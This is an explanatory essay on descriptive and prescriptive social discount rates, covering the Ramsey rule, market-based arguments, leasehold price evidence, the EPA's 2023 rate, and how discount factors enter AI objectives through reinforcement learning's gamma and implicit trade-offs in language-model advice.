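# Descriptive and prescriptive discount rates for AI objectives

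## What a discount rate does and where AI systems get one

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a future cost or benefit counts for less than the same one today. Companies use discount rates to choose investments, and governments use them to decide whether a railway, a vaccine programme or a cut in carbon emissions is worth its price. Economists call the rate for such public decisions the social discount rate. It is the yearly rate at which a society marks down future costs and benefits measured in goods or money.

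Economists disagree about where the discount rate should come from. Some take a descriptive approach and infer it from market returns and people's saving choices. Others take a prescriptive approach and derive it from ethical arguments about what people owe to those who live later. The resulting rates can differ enough to change whether a long-lived project is judged worthwhile.

An AI system's objective is whatever its makers build or train it to pursue, whether they write it as a formula or the system learns it from examples and guidance. An objective that covers more than one moment needs some way to weigh a result next week against one in fifty years. Sometimes an engineer sets those weights deliberately, but often they come from a default setting or emerge from training, and nobody has thought of them as a judgment about the future.

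### Present value

The basic calculation starts from a trade. Suppose a society can give up some consumption today in order to have one more unit of consumption some years from now. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, a philosopher's survey of the economics literature, defines the social discount factor as the point at which that sacrifice stops being worth making. When the yearly rate is constant, the factor is e^(−rate × years), where e is about 2.718. Multiplying a future benefit by the factor gives its present value:

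present value = future benefit × e^(−rate × years)

At a discount rate of 1 percent, a benefit of $1 million that arrives in 100 years is worth about $368,000 today (a factor of e^−1, or about 0.368). At 5 percent, it is worth about $6,700 (e^−5, or about 0.0067), roughly one fifty-fifth as much.

Because time is in the exponent, the choice of rate matters much more for distant dates than for near ones. If the $1 million arrives in ten years, the two rates give about $905,000 and $607,000, a difference that other uncertainties in a project could easily exceed. If it arrives in 200 years, they give about $135,000 and $45.

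These figures assume continuous compounding. Many published tables compound once a year instead, which changes little. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used yearly compounding in its 1996 *Summary for Policymakers* on the economics of climate change. In that summary, $1,000 of damage a century away has a present value of $370 at 1 percent and $7.60 at 5 percent.

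### Goods and welfare

A discount rate can apply to goods, such as dollars, grain and hours of electricity, or to welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. Much of the confusion in arguments about discounting comes from mixing the two.

A planner who cares equally about present and future people can still have a reason to discount future goods. If people in 2126 are much richer than people today, an extra $100 will do less for them than for someone now, just as it does less for a millionaire than for a cleaner.

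Discounting welfare is a stronger step. Greaves gives the example of curing a headache in an earlier or a later year. The sufferer's psychology, circumstances and deserts are the same in both cases, so the cure does exactly as much good whenever it comes. Someone who still values the later cure less has a positive rate of pure time preference, written δ (delta). This is the yearly rate at which future welfare counts for less only because it comes later.

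The standard economic model separates pure time preference from the effect of getting richer. A planner adds up welfare across time, and each date contributes the product of three quantities: a weight for that date, the number of people alive, and the welfare each of them gets from consumption. The date weight accounts for all of the pure time preference, and the curve that turns consumption into welfare accounts for the effect of getting richer.

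The model achieves this clarity through heavy simplification. It represents everything that makes a life go well as one quantity, called consumption, and treats everyone alive at a given date as if they consumed the same amount. Greaves describes the second simplification as far from innocuous. The IPCC summary warns that some effects of climate change are hard to convert into consumption, for practical or ethical reasons, and that a social discount rate is then hard to apply to them.

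### The Ramsey rule

The rule that combines these pieces follows from the trade described above. It is named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who asked in 1928 how much a nation should save.

If people today give up a small amount k of consumption so that people t years from now receive one extra unit, the welfare cost is k times what an extra unit is worth to people today. The welfare gain is what an extra unit is worth to those future people, multiplied by e^(−δt) if the planner has any pure time preference, at rate δ. The break-even k makes the cost equal the gain.

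Now suppose consumption per person grows at a steady yearly rate g. Suppose also that the value of an extra unit falls by η (eta) percent whenever consumption rises by 1 percent. After t years of growth an extra unit is worth e^(−ηgt) times what it is worth today. The break-even k is therefore e^(−δt) × e^(−ηgt), which is e^(−(δ + ηg)t). That is a discount factor with a constant yearly rate, and the rate is the Ramsey rule:

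social discount rate = δ + ηg

With δ at zero, η at 2 and growth at 2 percent, the rule gives a discount rate of 4 percent. So a planner who counts all welfare equally, whatever its date, can still discount money at 4 percent a year. If δ is 1 percent instead, the rate is 5 percent, and only one of those five percentage points comes from discounting later welfare. The rate can also be negative if δ is zero and people expect to become poorer, because an extra unit of consumption is then worth more later than now. The derivation covers only projects small enough to leave the economy's growth path unchanged.

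The terms differ in how far evidence can settle them.

Growth, g, is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person, so people who disagree about g disagree about a forecast. Greaves calls it straightforwardly empirical but stresses how uncertain it is.

Pure time preference, δ, is harder to classify because the symbol covers both people's actual impatience and the discount, if any, that a society ought to apply to the welfare of people not yet born. Psychologists and economists can measure impatience, but the right discount is a moral question. Measurements of impatience cannot answer it without the further premise that observed impatience should govern public choices.

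The elasticity of marginal utility, η, describes how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer. For someone who consumes twice as much, an extra dollar does half as much good at η = 1 and a quarter as much at η = 2. η seems partly psychological, since it concerns how much people actually gain from consuming more. But it also measures aversion to inequality, because it determines how much a planner will take from a rich person to give a smaller sum to a poor one. In the Ramsey rule, the rich person is usually the one who lives later. A high η therefore raises the discount rate in a growing economy, so someone who dislikes inequality may end up doing less for the future.

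The market return, r, is the real yearly return on investments. It is not a term in the rule, and it differs between safe government bonds and risky shares, so even someone who wants to rely only on facts must choose which return to use. Saving links r to the rule. Suppose investments return 6 percent while δ + ηg is 4 percent. Society would then gain by consuming less and investing more. As it did so, the return on further investment would tend to fall and consumption would grow faster, until the two rates were equal. This equality holds when saving is optimal, but actual saving may not be optimal.

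When the figures diverge, a case Greaves works through, each applies to a different comparison. For example, if the discount rate for consumption is 4 percent and alternative investments return 6 percent, a project that returns 5 percent is better than consuming the money now but worse than those investments. Some disputes about "the" discount rate end once the parties say whether they are comparing the project with consumption or with another investment, but many persist because the parties also disagree about δ and η.

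### The descriptive and prescriptive approaches

Kenneth Arrow, Joseph Stiglitz and four others introduced the labels "descriptive" and "prescriptive" in a chapter of the IPCC's second assessment report in 1996 (Kelleher and Wagner 2018).

The descriptive approach bases the discount rate on market returns or on people's observed choices about saving, borrowing and investing, rather than on moral principles.

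The prescriptive approach bases the discount rate on ethical arguments about what is owed to people at different times. Its supporters typically argue for values of δ and η, take g from a forecast, and calculate the rate with the Ramsey rule.

In the 1996 summary, building the rate from pure time preference and growth tended to give between 0.5 and 3 percent a year, while market returns on long-term, risk-free public investments ran from 3 to 6 percent after inflation. The ranges meet at 3 percent, but most of the values inside them would lead to quite different climate policies. The panel's next assessment put descriptive rates higher. The IPCC's *Discounting* section gives at least 6 percent, and in some cases much more, for the rates that savers and investors apply in everyday decisions. The observed rate therefore depends on whether it is taken from returns on safe public investment or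 from household choices.

The split between descriptive and prescriptive approaches is a simplification. Kelleher, in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, separates five approaches and argues that three of them are to some degree compatible. For instance, an analyst can use the Ramsey rule and still be descriptive by choosing δ and η so that the result matches a market return. The two camps differ in the kind of reason they accept for choosing a rate. The IPCC summary described that choice as partly "a question of values".

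### How a rate enters an AI system

An explicit rate in a plan or a cost-benefit calculation is the source of discounting closest to ordinary economics. Suppose a city asks an AI system whether to spend $100,000 now on drainage that will prevent $1 million of flood damage in a century. The drainage is worth its cost only if the discount rate is below about 2.3 percent. If the city doesn't supply a rate, the system has to take one from elsewhere, perhaps a government manual or the most common figure in its training documents. The IPCC asked analysts to state the rates they use so that others could compare results. The same advice applies to AI systems, because a reader who can see the rate can redo the calculation with a different one.

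Reinforcement learning brings in a rate of a more hidden kind. In this method of training, a system called an agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In the usual setup a designer multiplies reward by a per-step discount factor, γ (gamma), for each step of delay. The agent then learns to maximise

reward now + γ × reward one step later + γ² × reward two steps later + …

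and so on without end. γ is a number between 0 and 1, usually just under 1. This has the same form as the present-value formula, and Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, trace it to the discounted-utility model that the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937. The reasons engineers have for using it are mostly not economic ones.

One reason to use a discount factor γ below 1 is that it keeps total reward finite. Without discounting, an agent that earns one point per step forever and an agent that earns two would both have infinite totals, which leaves no way to rank them. With γ = 0.99, the totals are 100 and 200. Discounting also helps algorithms converge. Many algorithms estimate the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of whatever comes next, and they repeat the estimate until it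 settles. A γ below 1 shrinks the error that each round inherits from the last. Discounting also leaves the agent less to predict, because it shortens the effective horizon, the number of steps beyond which the agent in practice neglects reward. A common rule of thumb puts that horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

For these reasons researchers often treat γ as a hyperparameter, a setting they tune until training goes well. For example, Fedus and colleagues trained agents on Atari video games to estimate the value of each situation under many values of γ at once, and found that this often improved on Rainbow, a strong existing agent. The improvement appeared even without the more human pattern of discounting that was the paper's main subject. The extra values of γ helped the agents learn, and did not depend on any judgment about whether a point scored later in the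 game is worth less than a point scored now.

### Whether γ is a claim about value

Economists and engineers often interpret the discount factor differently. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes economics as an inference culture, in which researchers try to recover preferences from data, and reinforcement learning as a control culture, in which engineers typically take the objective as given and look for the best way to pursue it. The discount factor is part of the objective, so an economist will tend to read 0.99 as a claim about somebody's preferences, which could be true or false, while an engineer may mean only that training worked at that value.

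Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, examined whether the discount factor engineers use can also represent preferences, as it does in economics. Pitis observed that the motivation for fixed discounting had been practical, and that nobody had established that it suits general use as a model of human preferences. In one example, an agent walks forever along a cliff on one of three parallel paths, low, middle or high. It can jump down a level but cannot climb back. The designer values the three paths at 100, 0 and 50 respectively. These values seem reasonable, but a standard three-state model with a fixed discount factor γ cannot reproduce the designer's full set of values, and it puts two of the paths in the wrong order for any γ below 1.

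Pitis then set out seven conditions that rational preferences over such sequences should meet. Under these conditions, the discount factor can vary with the situation and the action instead of being a fixed γ. It can even exceed 1 for a while, provided that discounting prevails in the long run.

The same paper also proves that, for any preferences that meet the seven conditions and have a best course of action, and for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, there is a reward function that makes that course of action optimal. A designer can therefore give an agent with γ = 0.5 and another with γ = 0.99 the same ideal behaviour by adjusting their rewards. An observer needs to know the rewards as well as γ to tell how an agent trades the present against the future. The equivalence holds only for the best behaviour, so real agents, which fall short of it, may still rank their inferior options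 wrongly.

γ can also be read as a description of the world. If an agent faces a constant chance of being shut down or destroyed at each step, it should weight each later reward by the probability that it will still be there to collect it. A γ of 0.99 then means a 1 percent chance of shutdown or destruction per step. Fedus and colleagues, building on work by the biologist Peter Sozou, point out that this justifies exponential discounting only when the agent knows the exact risk. If the agent is uncertain about the risk, it should use a different curve. Under one natural form of uncertainty, the weight on a reward t steps away is 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive constant. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, much as human and animal impatience does in experiments. The economists' δ has the same ambiguity. Greaves notes that one well-known value in climate economics, 0.1 percent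 a year, is an allowance for the risk of human extinction and not a preference for earlier welfare.

Even if a designer intends γ as a judgment about the future, how steeply it discounts over time depends on the length of a step. With daily steps and γ = 0.99, reward a year away keeps about 2.5 percent of its weight (0.99^365 ≈ 0.025). With yearly steps and the same γ, reward a century away keeps about 37 percent. As continuously compounded yearly rates, the daily agent discounts at about 367 percent and the yearly agent at about 1 percent. An agent that acts once a second at γ = 0.99 gives half weight to a reward 69 seconds away and almost none to a reward an hour away.

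Pitis compares this with interest, where a yearly rate is larger than a monthly one for the same loan. The comparison also shows why choosing γ by eye is unhelpful. A designer who wanted a 2 percent yearly rate in an agent with daily steps would need a γ of about 0.999945. Small changes near 1 also have large effects. Moving γ from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant, endless stream of reward from 100 to about 111 times the reward per step.

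The unit of reward matters as much as the length of the step. γ represents the whole social discount rate if reward is measured in money, but only δ if it is measured in welfare. An engineer who applied a 4 percent rate from a government manual to rewards measured in welfare could make a serious mistake without noticing. That rate might rest entirely on the expectation that people will be richer, with δ at zero. Applied to welfare, it would give a life saved a century from now less than 2 percent of the weight of a life saved today.

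### Rates that nobody wrote down

Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots and many AI agents, can also acquire a tendency to favour sooner or later results without anyone programming it explicitly. Developers train these models on large bodies of text and then adjust them using feedback on their answers. When a model advises on whether to repair a roof this year, or how a ministry should rank its health programmes, its advice implies some trade-off between sooner and later results. Researchers can estimate that trade-off by offering the model choices between sooner and later rewards, much as economists do with people.

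Reinforcement learning is often part of this training, so the developer's settings may include a γ. It controls how the training spreads credit across steps, each typically a fragment of a word, a whole answer or an action on a computer. It has no fixed relation to how the finished model's advice weighs outcomes in 2030 against outcomes in 2130. A developer could set γ to exactly 1 for these short tasks, so that training does not discount delayed rewards, and still end up with a model whose advice favors taking the money now.

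## The case for taking the rate from markets and behaviour

People who take the discount rate from markets usually rely on one of two arguments. The opportunity-cost argument is that a public project should earn at least as much as the same money would earn elsewhere. The deference argument is that a government should weigh the present against the future as its citizens already do. The two often appear together because both lead to a market return, r, but they have different premises, so an objection can defeat one without defeating the other.

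### The opportunity-cost argument

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for work on climate change, is the best-known defender of market-based rates. Kelleher (2019), in *Reflections on the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize Awarded to William Nordhaus*, quotes Nordhaus's own account of the "opportunity cost approach". A country that borrows abroad at 5 or 10 percent, Nordhaus wrote, would be poorly served by putting scarce funds into wind farms that yield 1 percent. Set out in steps, the argument is:

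1. Money that a society does not spend on a project can earn r a year in other investments.
2. A project that returns less than r therefore leaves the future with less than those investments would.
3. A society should not choose a project when the same money could leave the future with more.
4. So it should accept a project only if the benefits, discounted at r, exceed the cost.

Kelleher gives the example of a climate project that costs $100 today and prevents $1,000 of damage in a century, a return of about 2.3 percent a year. If capital markets pay 6 percent, the $100 would instead grow to roughly $40,000. Investing $2.50 today would produce the $1,000.

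This argument doesn't depend on impatience, since someone who cares equally about people today and people in 2126 should still prefer to leave the latter $40,000. Greaves notes that Bjørn Lomborg argued similarly against cutting emissions, saying that many unfunded development projects in poor countries offer higher returns.

The argument covers only things that a society can invest. Money and machinery can be used to produce more of both, but nobody can invest a year of good health now to get two years of good health later. The argument therefore supports discounting goods at r but gives no reason for pure time preference, δ.

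The first premise holds only if someone would make the alternative investment. If a government rejects a sea wall and cuts taxes instead, and people spend the tax cut, future generations get neither the wall nor the $40,000. The return also has to last, because the $40,000 figure assumes 6 percent a year for a hundred years, with all earnings reinvested. If the return fell to 3 percent after fifty years, the $100 would grow to only about $9,000.

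Market failure creates a further difficulty because investors' returns can differ from society's. A coal-fired power station might pay its owners 7 percent but return far less to society because its smoke and emissions harm other people. Greaves calls it "wildly implausible" to assume that private and social returns are equal, since such side effects are everywhere.

Because of taxes, the arguments from opportunity cost and deference support different rates. Suppose a company earns 7 percent before tax and its shareholders keep 4 percent. If a public project displaces the company's investment, society loses the full 7 percent, because the tax would have gone to the public. But the shareholders have shown only that they will put off spending for a 4 percent return. Opportunity cost therefore supports a discount rate of 7 percent, while deference to the shareholders' choices supports 4 percent.

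A defender can reply that the analyst should correct r for taxes and side effects and use the corrected figure. That is reasonable, but it makes the method less simple than it first appears. To correct the return on a coal-fired power station, an analyst needs a price for climate damage, which depends on the discount rate.

Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, also considers a compromise in which governments apply a low rate to climate policy and leave the rest of the economy at market rates. He rejects this as a roundabout way to slow warming, because a direct limit would be more efficient and more transparent if the aim is to prevent dangerous climate change. This is a good objection to choosing a discount rate to reach a policy already decided on. It is weaker against someone who uses a low rate because they expect nobody to make the alternative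 investment.

### Whether the proceeds reach the people harmed

The second and third premises treat "the future" as one person, but the $40,000 and the $1,000 of damage may fall to different people. The heirs of today's shareholders would own the invested money, while the flood might ruin farmers on another continent.

Economists often judge a policy that helps some people and harms others by asking whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. A policy can pass this test, known as the Kaldor-Hicks test, even if no compensation is paid. Heal, Kaufman and Millner (2023), in *Discounting the Distant Future*, reply that compensation does little for the people harmed if they never receive it. They doubt that the people worst affected by climate change in the far future will receive any. They add that economists have known since the 1970s that the test can rank social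 outcomes inconsistently.

Descriptivists can point out that societies do compensate later generations broadly, by passing on schools, knowledge, infrastructure and protected land. This answers the charge that the future receives nothing. But the people whom a particular project would have protected may not get a share, and the argument is weaker where money is a poor substitute for what they lost.

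A narrower version of the argument survives these objections. Kelleher argues that the market rate is the right one for finding deals that would leave both present and future people better off. People today would borrow to pay for cutting emissions, and the people who enjoy the better climate would repay the loan. Suppose people a century from now would pay $1,000 to avoid some damage, and the interest rate is 6 percent. If prevention costs $2 today, the debt grows to about $800 and future people gain about $200. If prevention costs $100, they would owe about $40,000 and would be better off accepting the damage.

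The market rate therefore identifies projects that need no sacrifice from anyone, provided that someone arranges the loan. Whether people today should make sacrifices for later generations is a separate question, and Nordhaus has accepted much of this point. At a 2012 symposium with the philosopher John Broome, Nordhaus distinguished climate policy, which removes waste, from distributional policy, which divides resources among generations, and said that earlier work should have emphasised the distinction. In a 2013 chapter that Kelleher quotes, Nordhaus also conceded that without further ethical assumptions the model's "optimal" path has "no compelling normative properties".

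### The deference argument

Greaves describes the second argument as an appeal to democracy. It has a factual premise and a moral one:

1. Market interest rates show how much future consumption people require in return for giving up some consumption now.
2. In a democracy, a government should trade present against future consumption at the same rate as its citizens.
3. So a government should discount at the market interest rate.

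The argument for the first premise is that lenders compete. If many people were willing to save for a 2 percent return while borrowers were paying 5 percent, these savers would rush to lend and the rate would fall. Heal and colleagues describe the idealised economy behind this reasoning, which has a market for every good at every date and in every possible circumstance. In that economy, a loaf of bread next year is a different good from a loaf today, and the interest rate reflects the difference between their prices.

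Nordhaus applies the idea to countries. According to Kelleher, he treats a society's actual saving, including the effects of its tax system and other policies, as evidence of its preferences. His model estimates how far countries with those preferences would cut emissions if they could trust one another to do their part. On this view, ethical arguments about discount rates are "largely irrelevant" to real investments and negotiations, because governments will compare a climate agreement with the returns available elsewhere.

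Disagreement about ethics is another reason to defer to markets and behaviour. Nordhaus (2006) points out that ethical principles such as requiring each generation to leave at least as much capital as it inherited, or giving priority to the poorest generation, lead to very different policies. A planner who follows one of these principles imposes it on people who reject it, whereas an interest rate at least has a basis outside the planner's own convictions.

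However, we can infer less about impatience from interest rates than this suggests. Suppose the market return is 5 percent and consumption grows by 2 percent a year. Nordhaus shows that the Ramsey rule fits these figures equally well with δ at 3 percent and η at 1, or with δ at zero and η at 2.5. The market data determine the total, δ + ηg, but not how much of it comes from impatience and how much from the effect of getting richer. The total is enough to discount a small sum of money in a growing economy. An analyst who needs δ itself, for example to weigh welfare or to work out the rate if growth stops, needs another source for η.

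Saving for oneself also differs from weighing other people's lives. A worker who gives up a holiday at 40 for more comfort at 70 bears the cost and receives the benefit. A policy with effects a century away moves costs and benefits between different people. Heal and colleagues argue that the descriptive approach confuses impatience about one's own future with impatience about other people's. Even if it is reasonable for someone to neglect their own old age, that does not give them the right to neglect somebody else's.

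The descriptivist can answer that people also save for their children and vote for governments that build things to last, and that a society's total saving reflects both. This answer has some force, but bequests go mainly to the saver's own family, and much public investment pays off within the voters' lifetimes. Nordhaus's method also assumes that governments have already used their policies to bring saving to the level their societies want, which is hard to check. If saving is too low because of a badly designed pension system, the method will treat that mistake as a preference.

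Individual behaviour is no easier to interpret. Many people borrow on credit cards or from payday lenders at rates far above the yield on government bonds. They may be impatient, or they may be poor and unable to borrow at lower rates. If they are poor, a planner who averaged the rates they pay into the social discount rate would be mistaking hardship for a considered view about the future.

People who are not yet born do not trade. Heal and colleagues acknowledge the narrow democratic reply that future generations matter only as far as living people care about them, but answer that governments arguably have a duty to all their citizens, including future ones.

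The second premise is a moral claim, so deference cannot avoid ethics altogether. Kelleher and Wagner (2018), in *Prescriptivism, risk aversion, and intertemporal substitution in climate economics*, argue that economists who keep moral reasoning out of their parameters should not present the results as policy recommendations. In their view, descriptive analysis can inform policy choices but cannot determine them. A descriptivist could accept this and openly defend deference as a principle of democratic government. But voting is also behaviour, so if citizens elect a government that promises to protect the distant future at high cost, a defender of market rates has to explain why people's saving is better evidence of what they want than their votes.

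### Which market return

Someone convinced by both arguments still has to choose a market. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative American think tank, argues for 7 percent, which it gives as the return on the New York Stock Exchange over the past two centuries. It notes that 3 percent is closer to the return on bonds. A payment of $1 million due in a century is worth about $50,000 today at 3 percent and about $900 at 7 percent.

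Shares pay more than safe bonds mainly because they are riskier. They tend to lose value in recessions, when people most need the money, so investors demand a higher average return. The Heritage Foundation bases its case for 7 percent on how many investments and years the average return covers. Wide coverage makes the average more reliable, but it cannot show that a particular public project is as risky as a share.

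The opportunity-cost argument holds only if a project is compared with investments of similar risk. Revenue from a toll road rises and falls with the economy, so the return on shares may be a suitable test. A grain reserve works like insurance because it is most valuable when harvests fail and people are poor, and people willingly hold insurance that returns less than a safe bond.

The right discount rate for a climate project could be above or below the safe rate. It is above if warming does most damage in futures where people are rich and have more to lose, and below if warming does most damage in futures where growth has been slow. Economists call this relationship between damage and growth the climate beta.

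Risk also exposes a weakness in the standard formula, which uses η to measure both how much people dislike uneven consumption over time and how much they dislike risk. These are different attitudes, and evidence about them gives different values. Some economists put the η needed to match people's behaviour towards risk between 2 and 10, while recent climate studies commonly use values between 1 and 1.45. If an analyst sets η at 5 to match attitudes to risk, with δ at zero and growth at 2 percent, the Ramsey rule gives a rate of 10 percent, far above the yield on any safe bond, before any allowance for uncertainty about growth.

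Finance economists avoid the problem by using Epstein-Zin preferences, a model with separate numbers for dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption. The model can combine a strong dislike of risk, which helps explain the high return on shares, with a milder dislike of uneven consumption, which fits the low return on bonds. Kelleher and Wagner report that this sometimes brings descriptive rates, which can be 5 percent or more, close to prescriptive rates, which can be as low as 1 percent. So part of the disagreement between the two approaches comes from using one number for both attitudes and has little to do with ethics.

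An AI system instructed to discount "at the market rate" would still have to choose which asset's return to use, decide whether to count taxes, and judge how risky the project is.

### Prices for the distant future

Active securities markets extend a few decades at most, according to Heal and colleagues, so they offer no direct price for a benefit a century away. Property is a partial exception in England, Wales and Singapore, where a buyer can own a home permanently, as a freehold, or for a fixed term, as a leasehold. New leases commonly run from 99 to 999 years, and the buyer pays nearly all the cost upfront. The price difference between a freehold and an otherwise identical leasehold is what buyers will pay today for the use of the home after the lease ends.

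Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, compared the prices of leasehold and freehold homes using sales in England and Wales from 2004 to 2013 and in Singapore from 1995 to 2013. They adjusted statistically for differences such as location and type of building. Homes with 100-year leases sold for 10 to 15 percent less than comparable freeholds, and homes with leases of 125 to 150 years sold for 5 to 8 percent less. Homes with more than 700 years left on the lease sold for the same price as comparable freeholds.

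A simple formula turns these gaps into discount rates. If rents grow at a constant rate and buyers discount at a constant rate r, then

price gap = e^(−(r − rent growth) × years left on the lease)

At a discount rate of 6.5 percent and rent growth of 2 percent, a 100-year lease should sell for only about 1 percent less than a freehold. The actual price gap was at least ten times as large. A gap of 12 percent implies that the discount rate exceeds rent growth by about 2.1 percentage points. Rents grew by roughly 0.5 percent a year after inflation, so the real discount rate was about 2.6 percent. Because rents are risky, the rate for a safe payment equally far in the future should be even lower.

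Housing as a whole returned 7 to 9 percent a year, so Giglio and colleagues concluded that buyers discount rents in the next few decades steeply and rents a century away much less. In *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues found that the rate for property falls steeply as the horizon lengthens, reaching 2.6 percent beyond 100 years. This affects the opportunity-cost argument, for which Nordhaus had cited a return on capital of 4 to 6 percent. That figure averages over income at all dates, so a descriptivist who wants a rate for the year 2126 has reason to use a lower one.

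The original study tested several other explanations for the price gap. Leasehold and freehold homes rented for similar amounts, which suggests they were of similar quality. They also took about the same time to sell and attracted similar buyers. There was no price gap between freeholds and leases of more than 700 years, which counts against a general preference for freeholds as the explanation.

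A recent replication weakens the British part of this evidence. Silva and Szumilo (2026), in *Rates of discount past*, used public records for the same places and years and reproduced the basic link between lease length and price. But the link disappeared when they controlled for the original length of each lease or compared only homes in the same building. These adjustments had made no difference in the original study. The price gap may therefore partly reflect differences between buildings with long and short leases. Comparisons within a building also leave less variation in lease length, so the result does not show that buyers ignore the distant future.

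Other British studies support a discount rate that falls over longer horizons, though they differ on its level. *The Time Value of Housing* (Bracke 2017) used sales from before 1993, when leaseholders had no right to extend their leases. It found a rate at 100 years of about 3 percentage points above rent growth, compared with about 2.1 in the calculation above. *Long-run Discount Rates* (Lai and Milcheva 2022) used repeat sales of the same homes and also found that the rate declines. Together, the studies give moderate support for low market rates at very long horizons, but they cannot establish the 2.6 percent figure precisely.

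Lease prices give weaker support to the deference argument. Someone who pays extra for a freehold expects to sell it or leave it to their heirs. The extra amount shows what private owners will pay for a distant asset they can pass on, but it is little evidence of how much they would give up for strangers.

### How the Environmental Protection Agency reached 2 percent

The US Environmental Protection Agency used a descriptive approach in 2023 when it revised its estimate of the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The agency's central discount rate starts at about 2 percent.

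The agency measured climate damage as lost consumption, so it looked for the rate at which people exchange consumption now for consumption later, rather than the return on company investment. It used the return on ten-year US government bonds, minus expected inflation, as its measure.

The average return depended on the period and on how the agency estimated the inflation investors had expected. Three methods gave averages of 1.55, 1.62 and 1.98 percent for 1991 to 2020, and 2.12, 2.48 and 2.80 percent for 1973 to 2020. The agency gave more weight to the later period, citing evidence of a lasting fall in interest rates since the 1990s. It chose starting rates of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 percent. The choice involved judgment as well as measurement, since the average for 2011 to 2020 alone was just 0.2 percent.

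The agency then chose values of δ and η so that the Ramsey rule reproduced the starting rate on average over the first decade, and the effective rate afterwards declined in line with statistical evidence about how uncertain future interest rates are. For the 2 percent case, this gave δ = 0.20 percent and η = 1.24. For the 1.5 percent case, it gave δ = 0.01 percent. This is almost the zero that many moral philosophers defend, but the agency reached it by fitting bond returns.

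Finally, the agency simulated thousands of possible futures and discounted the damage in each at a rate based on that future's economic growth. With the central values, the discount rate is about 3.9 percent in a future where consumption grows by 3 percent a year, and about 0.8 percent in one where it grows by 0.5 percent. Damage therefore counts for more in futures where people are poorer.

### Criticism of the agency's method

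Heal and colleagues published their critique in June 2023, in response to the agency's draft. In some of their objections, they accept that market prices are the right starting point. The agency fitted its model to bonds that mature in ten years and then applied it to damage hundreds of years away. This may make the long-run rate too high, because people tend to be less impatient about delays in the distant future. And where many markets are missing, infinitely many models of people's preferences fit the prices that do exist, so the data cannot be used to tell which of them would value a benefit in 2300 correctly.

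They also accuse the agency of picking one convenient asset. A model of how people value the future should explain share prices as well as bond prices, and the agency's model is known to do this badly.

The agency starts from a safe rate because its method accounts for risk elsewhere, by linking climate damage to economic growth in each simulated future. Adding the extra return on shares to the discount rate would count that risk twice. But the calculation uses the same η for risk and for time, and the agency acknowledged that its values of η may be too low to represent people's dislike of risk.

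The remaining objections apply to any market-based rate, however well an analyst measures it: unborn people do not trade, the losers may never receive compensation, and private impatience is a poor guide to what one generation owes another. EPA acknowledged the ethical side of the choice but, according to its published responses to the draft's expert reviewers, did not change the core methodology in the final version (EPA 2023).

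EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, made the opposite criticism. It asked the agency to raise its starting rates to between 3 and 5 percent so that they would fit a wider set of evidence.

The agency argued that market data were the most transparent basis available for the discount rate and were consistent with standard cost-benefit analysis. Heal and colleagues sympathise, because opponents scrutinise the agency's figures and challenge them in court, and a bond yield is easier to defend than a moral judgment. But they reply, with an argument borrowed from the philosopher Michael Sandel, that the market decides moral questions that are kept out of public debate.

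## The case for deriving the rate from ethical argument

Supporters of the prescriptive approach want people to argue these moral questions openly. They usually begin with pure time preference, δ, and most conclude that it should be zero or nearly zero. They then have to choose η, which can change the discount rate just as much.

### The impartiality argument

The argument against pure time preference is short:

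1. A given amount of welfare matters equally, whoever has it.
2. The date at which someone lives makes no moral difference in itself.
3. So a planner should give welfare the same weight at every date, apart from allowing for the chance that nobody will be there to enjoy it.

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that the date at which a person exists cannot affect the value of their happiness "from a universal point of view". He made an exception for uncertainty, since people are less certain how their actions will affect later generations, or whether those generations will exist.

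Ramsey took the same view in his 1928 paper on saving, where he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, points out that this states a belief without arguing for it, but he still finds the philosophers' case hard to rebut. If δ is 2 percent, the welfare of people living 35 years from now counts half as much as that of people today, which he thinks is difficult to justify.

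In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1981) suggested that people who discount for time are usually responding to something else that roughly correlates with it. Predictions about the distant future are often wrong, later generations may be richer, and parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. These may be good reasons to give some future benefits less weight, but an analyst should adjust for uncertainty, wealth or kinship directly, because none of them changes by a fixed percentage each year. Some predictions even become more reliable with distance. For example, a house standing today is more likely to have collapsed by 2300 than by 2050.

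Parfit used birth defects to show how a discount rate can mislead. Suppose a policy will cause a defect in twenty years, and $100,000 would compensate the person harmed. If investments return 5 percent, the government can cover this by setting aside about $37,000 now. A later defect is therefore cheaper to compensate, but it is just as bad for the person who has it. If the government never pays, perhaps because it cannot identify the victims, the lower cost of compensation is irrelevant. An analyst whose discount rate reflects that lower cost might still treat the later defect as little more than a third as important as the same defect today.

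### Two problems for a positive rate

A positive δ also conflicts with the Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Greaves takes this argument from the economist Tyler Cowen. If Sarah could live in this century or the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and the choice affected nobody else, then the later life would be the better outcome by the Pareto principle. But at a δ of 1 percent, a century's delay cuts the weight of her welfare by 63 percent, so the planner would choose the worse life for her. The case is unusual because most people could not have been born a century later, although a frozen embryo would make it possible.

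The other problem, for which Greaves refers to John Broome's work, concerns the past. If a planner applies δ = 1 percent backwards as well as forwards, a death in 1826 counts as about seven times as bad as a similar death in 2026, which seems absurd. If the planner discounts only the future, the ranking of two events depends on when someone ranks them.

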